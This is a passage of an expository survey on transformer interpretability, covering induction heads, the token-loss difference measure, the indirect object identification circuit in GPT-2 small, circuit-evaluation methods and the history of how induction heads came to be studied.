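The HAPAX models can show what the 2022 measure of in-context learning, the token-loss difference, responds to. In the normal model, this difference jumped early in training, as it had in Olsson and colleagues' models. In the HAPAX model, it stayed near zero and then became negative, so the model predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. By this measure the HAPAX model had failed to learn in context, yet it performed about as well as the normal model on translations and past tenses.

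A model that has learned to avoid copying can get a negative value because its predictions get worse as the passage goes on. Later tokens have more text before them, so more of them continue a pair of tokens that has already appeared, and the model will do badly on many of these. Godey and Artzi (2026) estimate in *Copy-Paste Language Models* that about 60% of the tokens in a large collection of educational web pages occur earlier in the same 4,000-token context.

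Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the token-loss difference using only passages in which simple copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these passages the normal model showed no sudden jump, so the jump in the original measure came from repeated pairs. The normal model's results were also statistically indistinguishable from those of the HAPAX model. Both models predicted later tokens better than earlier ones, so context helped them in ways that did not depend on repeated pairs.

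This supports the 2022 finding about the phase change, since induction heads do appear to cause the jump in the token-loss difference. However, the jump mostly reflects copying, which induction heads do by definition. Olsson and colleagues chose the measure for its breadth, but repetition dominates the total because it is so common in ordinary text. The measure is therefore a poor guide to when a model learns to infer a new task.

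### Adding copying instead of removing it

If induction heads drove few-shot learning, extra training on copying might improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, inserted short exercises into ordinary training text. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string. At the start of training, an exercise preceded half of the natural texts on average, and this share fell steadily to zero. Other versions reversed the second string or mixed the two directions. The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and at each size the amount of computation was the same with and without the exercises.

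The exercises did not reliably improve few-shot accuracy. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best billion-parameter model trained with exercises averaged 24.3%, compared with 24.2% for the one trained on natural text alone. On 19 simpler tasks, many of which involve changing or selecting words, the billion-parameter model trained on natural text alone did best. The exercises also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, perhaps because the exercises replaced some of that text in training.

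The paper concludes that strengthening a mechanism does not make a model depend on it. The evidence that the exercises strengthened induction is clearest in the smaller models, where induction heads appeared in earlier layers after the exercises. In the billion-parameter models, natural text produced earlier and stronger peaks than the exercises did, so the lack of a few-shot benefit at that size may mean only that the exercises failed to strengthen induction.

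Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction head from each layer and tested the models on the 19 simpler tasks. In the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text, accuracy fell by 19.5% of its original value, compared with 4.0% when random heads were removed. In the model trained with forward copying, the drops were 14.5% and 2.6%. At all three sizes, the model trained only on natural text lost the most. The forward-copying exercises may have spread copying over more heads, so that losing one mattered less. These drops do not contradict the exclusion results, because the removed heads could include function-vector heads and the answer to some of the tasks is a word from the prompt.

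Godey and Artzi gave their models another way to copy. An additional output selects an earlier token and proposes it as the next one, and a learned weight $\lambda$ mixes this proposal with the ordinary prediction:

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}$$

Models with this output relied on fewer induction heads. Even so, a 1.7-billion-parameter version with full attention scored 28.3% on few-shot tasks with long prompts, up from 20.7% without the extra output. The extra output seems to have replaced some of the induction heads' function, so a model with few induction heads may still copy a lot.

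## A task-specific circuit for comparison: indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research started with one narrow ability and looked for all the attention heads behind it, whereas research on induction heads started with a mechanism and asked which abilities depend on it. The team studied how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called this task indirect object identification because the missing name is the indirect object of "gave". The circuit they found includes induction heads, but in an unexpected role.

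### The task and the proposed algorithm

The prompts come from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". B is the subject and A is the right answer. The researchers filled the gaps with single-token names, places and objects, and used the two names in either order. They scored the model by the logit difference (the logit of the right name minus that of the subject). GPT-2 small averages 3.56, so the right name is typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It ranks the right name higher in 99.3% of prompts.

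The proposed algorithm has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. It uses no grammar but gives the right answer on every prompt the templates can produce. Wang and colleagues attributed it to 26 of the model's 144 heads, which they grouped into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Active at | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
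| Previous-token | 2 | the word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | the second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and also supply its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | the final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
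| Name mover | 3 | the final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | the final "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | the final "to" | Help to copy the right name if the name movers are missing |

The circuit includes each head only at the position shown, so it covers just 1.1% of all combinations of head and position.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

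The researchers started at the output and worked back. To separate a head's direct effect on another head from effects that pass through heads in between, they developed a method called path patching. It pairs each prompt with one from the same template that has three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name is repeated there, so there is no single right answer. To test whether head X affects the queries of head Y, they took these steps:

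1. Run the model on both prompts and record every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt with X's output from the three-name prompt and every other head's output fixed at its original value. Record the queries that Y would compute.
3. Run the original prompt again with those queries in Y and measure the change in the logit difference.

The researchers applied path patching to the logits and found three name movers, including head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). These heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. The researchers also multiplied name representations by the heads' output-value matrices. In over 95% of cases, the name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

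The name movers' queries depend mainly on the four S-inhibition heads. To find out what these heads contribute, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with ones from sentences in which the names, their positions or both had changed. The results roughly followed

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the information about the subject's position is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. $T$ is 1 if the information about the subject's identity is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it concerns the other name. Position affects the difference more than twice as much as identity. When both were reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the output favored "John" almost as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

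### Induction heads as a source of position

The duplicate-token and induction heads provide the position information. At the second "John", an induction head attends to "and", which followed the first "John". In ordinary induction, it would promote "and" as the next word. That doesn't help here, because the model has to predict a name four words later. The S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John".

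The researchers tested this by replacing the outputs of both classes of heads with outputs from sentences where the names were in different positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads directly did. Changing the names but keeping their positions caused less than 8% of that drop.

Two of the four induction heads pass the random-token test for both prefix matching and copying. The researchers called the other two "fuzzy", meaning that their attention is more diffuse, not that they match words by similarity. Path patching showed that the induction heads' keys depend on the two previous-token heads, as in the two-layer toy model. The team looked for the pointer-arithmetic version that Olsson and colleagues had reported in GPT-2 but found no significant effect. They did not work out how the S-inhibition heads extract a position from an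 induction head's output.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on three-name prompts from the same template. This mean ablation preserves the grammar those prompts share. They did not ablate the MLP layers.

The measured effect of removing a head depends on which prompts are used for the average. In an early version of the work, the researchers averaged over the original two-name prompts, and removing the induction and duplicate-token heads seemed to do little. That average still contained the information that one name appeared twice, though not which one.

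They then set three criteria, in which $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $K$ is a set of heads removed from both $M$ and $C$.

**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model. Its logit difference was 3.10 against 3.56, or 87%.

**Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after the same heads are removed from each, so that

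$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every choice of $K$. The backup name movers show why this is needed. When the researchers removed all three name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A circuit that left out those other heads could be faithful and still miss part of what the model can do. Removing random sets of heads, or one class at a time, revealed only small gaps. A search designed to find bad cases produced gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the strictest test, and the sets of heads responsible mixed several classes in ways the researchers could not interpret.

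**Minimality** means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, "Interpretability in the Wild" found a set of other heads whose removal made that head's contribution visible. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value, but some did little more. The induction heads matter considerably by this test. With all four removed, the circuit's logit difference fell to 0.97, and restoring one raised it to 2.12.

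A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But it was less complete, so anyone comparing the two on faithfulness alone would have chosen the worse explanation.

### Stricter tests of the same circuit

One of the researchers later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, the replacement test that Redwood had used on induction heads. With the MLP layers unrestricted, the circuit kept about 50% of the original logit difference, though the standard deviation across prompts was larger than the average. In a stricter version, which limited the routes through MLP layers, the circuit kept 22%.

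The gap between 87% and 50% comes partly from how the circuit was tested. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven circuit studies and found that no two were the same. They showed that seemingly small choices can change a circuit's score substantially, such as whether to replace a head's entire output or only what it sends along one connection. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by replacing the outputs of whole heads.

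The published circuit's faithfulness score also depends on what replaces the activations of the missing heads. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report a score of 0.956 with averages, but 0.644 with activations from individual three-name prompts. The 87% is therefore best read as a result about the circuit together with template averages, which supply a steady background that the rest of the model normally has to compute.

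The circuit explains GPT-2 small's correct answers much better than its errors. Zhang's team looked at those errors, which occurred on about 0.9% of the prompts they generated. With averages filled in for the rest of the model, the circuit's answer matched the model's on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. In most cases where the model wrongly predicted the subject, the circuit predicted the correct name.

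They then restored omitted heads at 63 positions. On a fresh set of prompts, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given. When the researchers replaced that information with information about a "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The model evidently uses the object, which the proposed algorithm leaves out.

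### Why the researchers chose this task

The researchers said they chose indirect object identification largely because it was a "crisp, algorithmic task". They expected such a task to involve discrete steps, which would be easier to match to discrete components than a loose collection of word associations. They also thought a single circuit would be more likely to handle all the prompts. Templates helped too, because replacing a name produces the matched prompt with a different answer that path patching requires.

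The researchers who studied indirect object identification called this kind of work "streetlight interpretability" because it examines only behaviours that researchers can already see clearly. They said the task is probably unrepresentative of how easy language models are to interpret in general. They used a working language model rather than a toy one partly to find out whether such analysis was feasible, and their success shows that it is in a favourable case.

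### Prompts that break the algorithm

The algorithm discards repeated names, so it should fail more often when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives her something. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of the originals. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They conceded that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

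This result also counts against the algorithm. If the model only discarded repeated names, it would have no basis for choosing when both were repeated, yet it still gave the right name the higher probability more than three quarters of the time.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why by comparing the logit differences of the model and the isolated circuit on prompts in which the correct name appears two or three times.

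| Times the right name appears | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The isolated circuit does better than the full model, but this is a side effect of the test. The circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John", so the test replaces their outputs at the second "Mary" with averages. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive information about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer. In the full model, some S-inhibition heads divide their attention between both repeated names.

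Restoring the missing connections from the extra copies of "Mary" brought the circuit's behavior much closer to the model's. The new circuits contained all 26 original heads, and 92% and 85% of their connections came from the original circuit. Nainani's team built the new circuits by adding to the old one, so a high overlap was likely, but path patching on the new prompts did identify the same name movers and S-inhibition heads. They also found that one of the previous-token heads attends mostly to whichever name comes first. The model's logit difference was 2.83 when the correct name came first and 1.20 when the subject came first.

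Name order matters even in the original prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt, and in GPT-2 small the circuits fell into two groups by name order. Name mover 9.9 is important in both groups but responds to different information in each. If the correct name comes second, as in "John and Mary", several earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. If it comes first, the name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive. Because the circuits differ by name order, the average over all templates in GPT-2 small combines at least two somewhat different mechanisms. In Pythia 160M, the circuits grouped by template wording instead.

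Performance also depends on the particular names. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in 1.35% of the roughly 9 million sentences that the templates, names and objects can generate in one of the two name orders. When Lisa gives something to Katie, the average logit difference is only 0.02, compared with 1.82 when Lisa gives something to anyone else on the list. Larger versions of GPT-2 make far fewer errors, at 0.04% for GPT-2 medium and 0.06% for GPT-2 large. A list of heads and their roles does not explain why Katie is harder than other names.

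### The same heads in another task

Finding circuits one by one would explain little about the whole model if every task had its own. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for overlap between tasks in GPT-2 medium. They first found much the same indirect object circuit in that model. They then studied prompts that list coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and ask for the colour of one of them.

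Of the 32 heads that mattered most for either the indirect object task or the colour task, 25 (78%) mattered for both. In both circuits, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer. The main difference is in the intermediate step, where the indirect object circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, whereas the colour circuit uses other heads to steer them towards the right object.

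GPT-2 medium chose the right colour only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This intervention requires knowing the answer, so it can't be used to repair the model. Some improvement was also expected, because the negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect object circuit. These results are better evidence that the model reuses that circuit.

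Overlap can also arise because some components are useful for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. Removing one task's circuit damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as removing the unrelated task's own circuit. They concluded that shared components do not necessarily mean a shared algorithm, and criticised Merullo's study on this point. The criticism only partly applies, because 14 of the 17 shared components in the one model Li and Subramani examined closely were MLP blocks, which Merullo's team did not count. Merullo's team also changed the heads' behaviour and checked the consequences.

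Finding the same head in the circuits for two tasks is not enough to show that it plays the same role in both. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models the same facts with different instructions. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, editing an early activation to switch the task changed which facts the same later heads responded to.

### Comparison with the induction circuit

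| | Induction circuit | Indirect object circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Any text with repetition, including random tokens | 15 templates with single-token names |
| Depth of explanation | Weights, in the toy model; mostly behaviour in larger ones | Mostly activations and the effects of changing them |
| Model | Two-layer attention-only model, then models of up to 13 billion parameters | GPT-2 small, then GPT-2 medium |
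| Reuse | Induction heads appear inside other circuits | Many of the same heads serve the colour task |

The narrow templates let the researchers know the right answer to every prompt and change one fact at a time, which is difficult in ordinary text. But the templates also limit the claim. An account of induction applies to any repeated text, so Redwood could test it on web pages and find out how much it missed. The indirect object circuit makes no definite prediction outside its templates, and adding one short sentence was enough to make its behavior differ from the model's.

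The two explanations also rest on different evidence. In the two-layer model, the weights show that a head matches a token with its earlier copy, whatever the token is. Wang and colleagues examined some weights, notably those the name movers use for copying, but said they had run out of time to check the induction heads in the same way. They also left the MLP layers unexplained, although removing all the MLP layers after the first made the model prefer the wrong name. The weight-level account of induction covers a model with no MLP layers.

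GPT-2 small is a much more realistic model than the two-layer one, and the explanation is more complicated. Accounting for one kind of sentence takes 26 heads, including eight backups and two that work against the correct answer, whereas the basic induction circuit needs two.

Induction heads are components of both the indirect object circuit and the colour circuit, so reuse is mainly one-way. Later heads in both circuits use the induction heads' output to find an earlier word, and the answer does not depend on predicting the token that the induction heads attend to.

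## Why a general copying mechanism became the first target

Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification because it looked like a task with discrete steps. The Anthropic researchers never described choosing induction heads that way, and their writing suggests that they found the heads partly by chance. But they did choose where to look, which made some discoveries much more likely than others.

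### What the participants recorded

Both Anthropic papers end with a statement of each author's contributions. In the first, Nelson Elhage and colleagues credit Chris Olah with discovering induction heads and developing the framework's foundational ideas. Elhage built the attention-only models, and Olah and Neel Nanda analysed them, relying heavily on earlier experiments by Elhage and by Catherine Olsson, who had characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads. In the second, Olsson and colleagues credit Olah with first finding the "induction bump" in a two-layer model's loss curve. Olah also suggested checking which tokens' losses changed most over the bump, and connected the bump to in-context learning. Olsson did most of the research that followed, including many rounds of experiments that were left out of the paper.

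It is unclear from either statement whether Olah noticed the heads or the bump first. The earliest public account is his Stanford CS25 lecture, *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, which he gave when he expected the papers to be a month or two away, or perhaps longer. He began with the puzzling observation that, early in training, models suddenly become much better at predicting tokens late in the context. This happens in two-layer attention-only models but never in one-layer ones, so he proposed to work out how both kinds work and compare them. About 45 minutes in, he introduced induction heads as the likely explanation.

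A lecturer may rearrange a story for the audience, though, and the papers present this one in the opposite order. The 2021 paper goes from toy models to induction heads, and the training curve appears only in its sequel. The outline of The Gradient Podcast's *Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage* (2022), an interview with the two researchers, also moves from the toy transformer to induction heads and then to in-context learning. These accounts don't settle the order of discovery, but in either order, the researchers didn't start by deciding to study copying. If they noticed the bump first, they were investigating the most conspicuous event in the training of small models. If they found the heads first, they were probably investigating composition, because only a few heads in the two-layer model took part in composition and those few stood out.

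In an interview on the podcast AXRP in early 2023, Nanda guessed that induction came first because it is very useful for predicting text, easy to spot in an attention pattern, and clean. He said that he had joined Anthropic after the discovery and could not really speak to its history.

Nanda also considered the 2021 framework paper the coolest he had worked on, but he saw its circuits, including induction heads, as secondary to the framework itself. The framework is a method of breaking a transformer into parts that researchers can study separately. On this view, induction heads were the first major result of a method intended for any circuit.

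Some of the reasons people give for the choice could have led researchers towards induction heads, while others could only have kept them interested after the discovery.

### Attention came before MLP layers

Elhage and colleagues give one reason themselves: they concentrated on attention heads because they had made much more early progress there. The mathematics of MLP layers was not the obstacle. In a one-layer transformer, the inputs to the MLP neurons expand in the same way as the logits do:

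$$a_i = W_I W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_I W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\, t_j$$

Here $W_I$ is the MLP layer's input matrix and $a_i$ lists each neuron's input at position $i$, before the nonlinear function. The first matrix shows which current tokens excite a neuron, and the others show which tokens excite it when a head attends to them. Multiplying the layer's output matrix by the unembedding then shows which next tokens the neuron promotes.

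A researcher can therefore identify a neuron's role if it has one a person would recognise, but most neurons did not. The main exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The researchers had theoretical reasons to expect more neurons to be interpretable. The nonlinear function should encourage features to line up with single neurons, and an MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so there is less pressure for features to share neurons. In notes he added in February 2023, Olah called MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness and cited new evidence that typical neurons respond to several unrelated things.

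Induction heads stood out from other attention heads because they were the main thing that a second layer added. One-layer models also have attention heads, and the same researchers had already described their copying and skip-trigrams.

Because the researchers started with attention-only models, they were bound to find attention heads behind in-context learning, which is one objection to the choice. But they could have found a mechanism other than induction. For example, the second layer might have worked mainly through virtual attention heads, and the team ran an experiment that could have shown this.

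Olsson and colleagues found heads with the same behaviour in transformers with MLP layers and up to 13 billion parameters, so induction heads are not an artefact of the toy models. But this result is weak evidence about how much MLP layers contribute to in-context learning. Elhage's team had acknowledged that they expected to understand less than a third of a standard transformer's parameters by studying attention alone, because many heads interact with MLP layers.

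### Copying is easy to recognise in the weights

Elhage and colleagues wanted to detect copying automatically more than any other behaviour. They thought a single number could summarise it unusually well, because a copying head maps a token to itself, and few other behaviours have such a simple signature.

Take a made-up vocabulary of "red", "green" and "blue", in that order, with columns for the token a head attends to and rows for the token it promotes:

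$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The head with matrix $C$ promotes the token it attends to, while the head with matrix $R$ promotes "green" after attending to "red", "blue" after "green", and "red" after "blue". All three eigenvalues of $C$ are 1, while those of $R$ are 1 and the complex pair $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$. In the Stanford CS25 lecture, Olah summarised a head by adding up its eigenvalues and dividing by the sum of their absolute values. This gives 1 for $C$ and 0 for $R$.

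A head that ran through the colours in reverse would have the same eigenvalues as $R$, so it would also score 0. The score can identify a copying head, but it can't be used to work out what association another head has learned. For example, it wouldn't distinguish a head that promoted "Paris" after attending to "France" from one with random weights.

The researchers had built a detector for copying, which could have biased them toward finding it. But reading the largest weights by eye led to the same conclusion about the one-layer heads, and the heads in the two-layer model also behaved as predicted on repeated random tokens. The bias is more likely to have affected what they overlooked, because positive eigenvalues can't show how many of the other heads were doing something equally systematic that lacks this signature.

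Working from the weights did have one clear advantage over a common alternative, which estimates a token's importance from the gradient (how much a tiny change there would alter the output). If a head gives a position a share $p$ of its attention, that share changes with the position's attention score $s$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial s} = p(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$ the rate is 0.25, and at $p = 0.98$ it is 0.02. The more strongly an induction head selects B, the less credit this method gives to the A before it, even though that A is why the head selects B. Elhage and colleagues suggested using induction heads as a test case for such methods.

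### A rule that applies to any tokens

Researchers can test the induction rule on random text, and the result is easy to see. On the AXRP podcast, Nanda gave the example of a 30-token string that starts at position 0 and appears again at position 100. At each position in the second copy, an induction head attends 99 positions back, which produces a diagonal stripe in a plot of the attention pattern. Someone looking through many heads would notice the stripe quickly, which may have helped steer the search toward induction heads.

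Nanda also argued that repetition gives a model some of its easiest gains. Most tokens are hard to predict with confidence. After a full stop, for example, even a good reader can predict little except that the next word probably starts with a capital letter. But if the first five tokens of a 30-token repeat are enough to identify it, the model can predict the other 25 almost perfectly.

Nanda also made an efficiency argument. If a model needs to treat each of 1,000 names as relevant to every other name, a table of ordered pairs would need 999,000 entries. The model could instead map all the names to one shared "name" direction and use a head that matches along it. Literal induction matches along a separate direction for each token, while fuzzy induction uses broader directions. Nanda therefore regarded induction heads as a deep part of how transformers work. Efficiency alone can't show that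 a trained model uses this method for a given task, but the later finding that heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku match on features such as "name of aunt or uncle" fits his account well.

A clean example can still give a misleading idea of other mechanisms, and even induction heads turned out to be more complicated than the rule suggests. In Redwood's tests, the simple circuit recovered well under half of their benefit. Nanda interpreted these results to mean that the strict circuit is correct and important but not necessarily the full explanation.

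Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, also asked why models have so many induction heads when repeating random tokens sounds like a single job. Nanda did not know. One of his guesses was that more heads add capacity, because two heads with the same attention pattern can together carry 128 numbers from one position to another, while a single head carries 64.

In principle, copying needs only two numbers. Nanda's construction places all $n$ tokens evenly around a circle and scores each possible output by how closely its direction matches the one that arrives. The right token scores 1, and its nearest neighbour on the circle scores $\cos(2\pi/n)$, so the margin between them is

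$$1 - \cos\frac{2\pi}{n} \approx \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}$$

The margin is about 0.002 with 100 tokens but about eight billionths with a vocabulary of 50,000, so the model would need enormous weights to predict confidently with the larger vocabulary. A model that Nanda trained to copy this way learned 100 tokens easily but struggled with 1,000. Extra dimensions would therefore make copying more reliable, and extra heads are one way to get them.

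His other guess was that the heads do slightly different things, such as requiring a longer match before they copy. Feucht and colleagues later separated token copying from concept copying, which also suggests that one label can cover different functions. The clear definition made induction heads easy to count, but it probably grouped together heads that differ in important ways.

Clean cases are still useful to study because a precise rule gives researchers something definite to check, which is how they found the behaviour that the rule does not explain. Redwood could measure the unexplained part of an induction head's behaviour because the rule specifies where the head should attend on any page of text. A vaguer hypothesis would have been harder to fault. This is a good reason to start with a simple mechanism, but other mechanisms may not be as simple, and the 26 heads of the indirect object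 circuit suggest that many will not be.

### A visible change in the loss

Most components of a model leave no visible trace in its average loss, so the bump was an unusually strong hint that something important had happened. The improvement of 0.4 nats is a little over half a bit, and picking the better of two samples is worth about one bit. In the Stanford CS25 lecture, Olah therefore compared the gain to letting the model sample twice at every other token and keep the better result, though he added that this understates it. The improvement in one-layer models is only about 0.1 nats.

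The bump also offered a link to research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss varies with its size, data and computing power. Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that one-layer transformers don't follow the same laws as deeper ones, and Olsson and colleagues thought a lack of induction heads could plausibly explain the difference. They hoped the phase change could be a "Rosetta stone" linking circuits to scaling laws, much as statistical physics links the motion of particles to temperature and pressure. As far as they knew, nobody had explained the mechanism behind a phase change in machine learning before.

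Averaging the loss over all tokens gives the most weight to common patterns. A mechanism that reduces the loss by 2 nats on one token in ten lowers the average by 0.2 nats. One that reduces it by 5 nats on one token in 10,000 lowers the average by only 0.0005 nats, too little to see on a graph, even if the mechanism produces a dangerous or valuable ability. Repetition is very common in ordinary text, so a search guided by the loss curve was likely to lead to copying. Şahin and colleagues' experiments with repeated pairs later confirmed that the token-loss difference has the same bias.

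The 2022 study's use of loss as a general measure is defensible, because any list of tasks chosen instead would have had its own biases. Training also minimises loss, so a mechanism with a large effect on it clearly matters to how well the model predicts text. But the loss curve cannot show that the mechanism matters equally for the abilities that made in-context learning famous.

Olsson and colleagues wrote that a possible link between induction heads and in-context learning mattered largely because researchers can understand induction heads, so the link would help explain in-context learning too. That is a good reason to test the hypothesis early, but it doesn't make the hypothesis more likely.

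### Recurrence across models and relevance to safety

Researchers started with small models partly because they hoped that circuits would recur in different models. Olsson and colleagues quote a comparison with anatomy from earlier work on vision. If each species had a completely different body plan, biologists would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals. The researchers could learn that induction heads recur only by finding them in one model and then looking in others, so recurrence doesn't explain why they noticed induction heads, though it does explain why they devoted a second paper to them.

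There is strong evidence that induction behaviour recurs across models, but weaker evidence that the same mechanism produces it each time, since GPT-2's pointer-arithmetic heads use a different one. Redwood's replication adds some evidence that the mechanism recurs. It found K-composition with a previous-token head in independently trained models, though these also had only two layers and no MLPs.

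The researchers also had safety reasons to study in-context learning. A model that adapts to its prompt may behave differently after a long conversation than it did in short tests. Some safety researchers also worried about mesa-optimisation, a hypothetical case in which a model develops its own internal process for pursuing an objective. Such a process could run while the model reads its prompt, without changing the weights. Finally, abrupt changes during training make it harder to prepare for harmful behaviour, and Olsson and colleagues thought that studying one such change closely might help them understand others.

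They reported no evidence of mesa-optimisers and concluded that induction heads were the main mechanism of in-context learning, at least in small models. This is only partly reassuring, because their experiments looked for copying and matching, not optimisation, and the same mechanism could do both. In his 2023 notes, Olah cited work by von Oswald and colleagues showing that a repeated mechanism similar to an induction head could learn a linear model from examples in the prompt by simulating gradient descent. A head that looks like an induction head could therefore be one step in an optimisation process.

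Safety would also have justified studying many other behaviours, so it doesn't by itself explain why researchers chose this mechanism. In the Stanford CS25 lecture, Olah named safety as a reason to reverse-engineer neural networks in general, but he said in-context learning was probably the most interesting and exciting thing about transformers. Curiosity seems to have influenced the choice at least as much as any specific risk.

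### How far "founding" is fair

Researchers had been looking inside language networks long before 2021. Barez and colleagues' history of the field goes back to the early 1990s, when researchers extracted finite-state automata (simple machines that move between a fixed set of states) from recurrent neural networks. By 2015, others had found individual neurons in such networks that track quotation marks, brackets and line length.

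Two projects on transformers from about the same time as the Anthropic papers have a more direct claim. Mor Geva and colleagues argued in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021) that MLP layers work like a store of patterns and responses. Without bias terms, an MLP layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n f(k_n \cdot x)\, v_n$$

where $f$ is the nonlinear function, $k_n$ is the pattern that neuron $n$ responds to, and $v_n$ is what the neuron adds to the stream when it finds that pattern. (These "keys" and "values" are unrelated to the ones in attention heads.) This is an account of the very layers that the Anthropic team left out.

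Filan asked on AXRP why the framework paper had ignored MLP layers if their function was already known. Nanda answered that the paper was about attention, and that the key-value account probably explains only a limited part of what MLP layers do. He warned that it is easy to mistake a small part of what a neuron does for all of it. If a neuron only added a second vector whenever a first was present, he argued, the earlier layer that wrote the first could have written both, so a useful neuron must use the nonlinearity in some more interesting way.

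That argument is compatible with much of Geva's account. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, activates only when both features are present. No single linear step could do this, but the neuron still matches a pattern and writes a response. Nanda said he had not engaged deeply with the paper and had heard mixed reports of attempts to replicate it, so his remarks are better evidence of how one Anthropic researcher saw MLP layers than of whether Geva's team was right.

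Kevin Meng and colleagues published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) within weeks of the second Anthropic paper. They took prompts that state a fact, added noise to the representation of the subject, and restored individual internal activations to see which brought back the right answer. The results pointed to middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. They then edited the weights of such a layer to change the model's output about a subject, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

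Meng's team worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, whereas Olsson and colleagues removed heads only from models with six layers or fewer. If a founding result is judged by successful intervention in a working language model, factual recall has at least as good a claim as induction heads. But Meng's team located an important site for facts without explaining step by step how the weights lead from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris". Elhage and colleagues named two heads in the two-layer model, explained what each reads and writes, and derived a prediction for text unlike anything in training.

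Induction heads can therefore reasonably be called the first major transformer circuit, but they are not the foundation of all research on how language models work, which also includes work by Geva and Meng and decades of earlier work on recurrent networks. Nanda's ranking suggests a further qualification, since he valued the general method above the circuit that made it famous.

### From replications to textbooks

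Induction heads quickly became a standard object of study. Two outside researchers confirmed parts of the account in comments published with the 2022 paper, and the framework paper came with a set of practice problems. Later studies by Crosbie and Shutova, Yin and Steinhardt, Aoyama and colleagues, and Kapl and colleagues all used versions of the random-token test to decide which heads to call induction heads. Some of these studies challenged the original claims.

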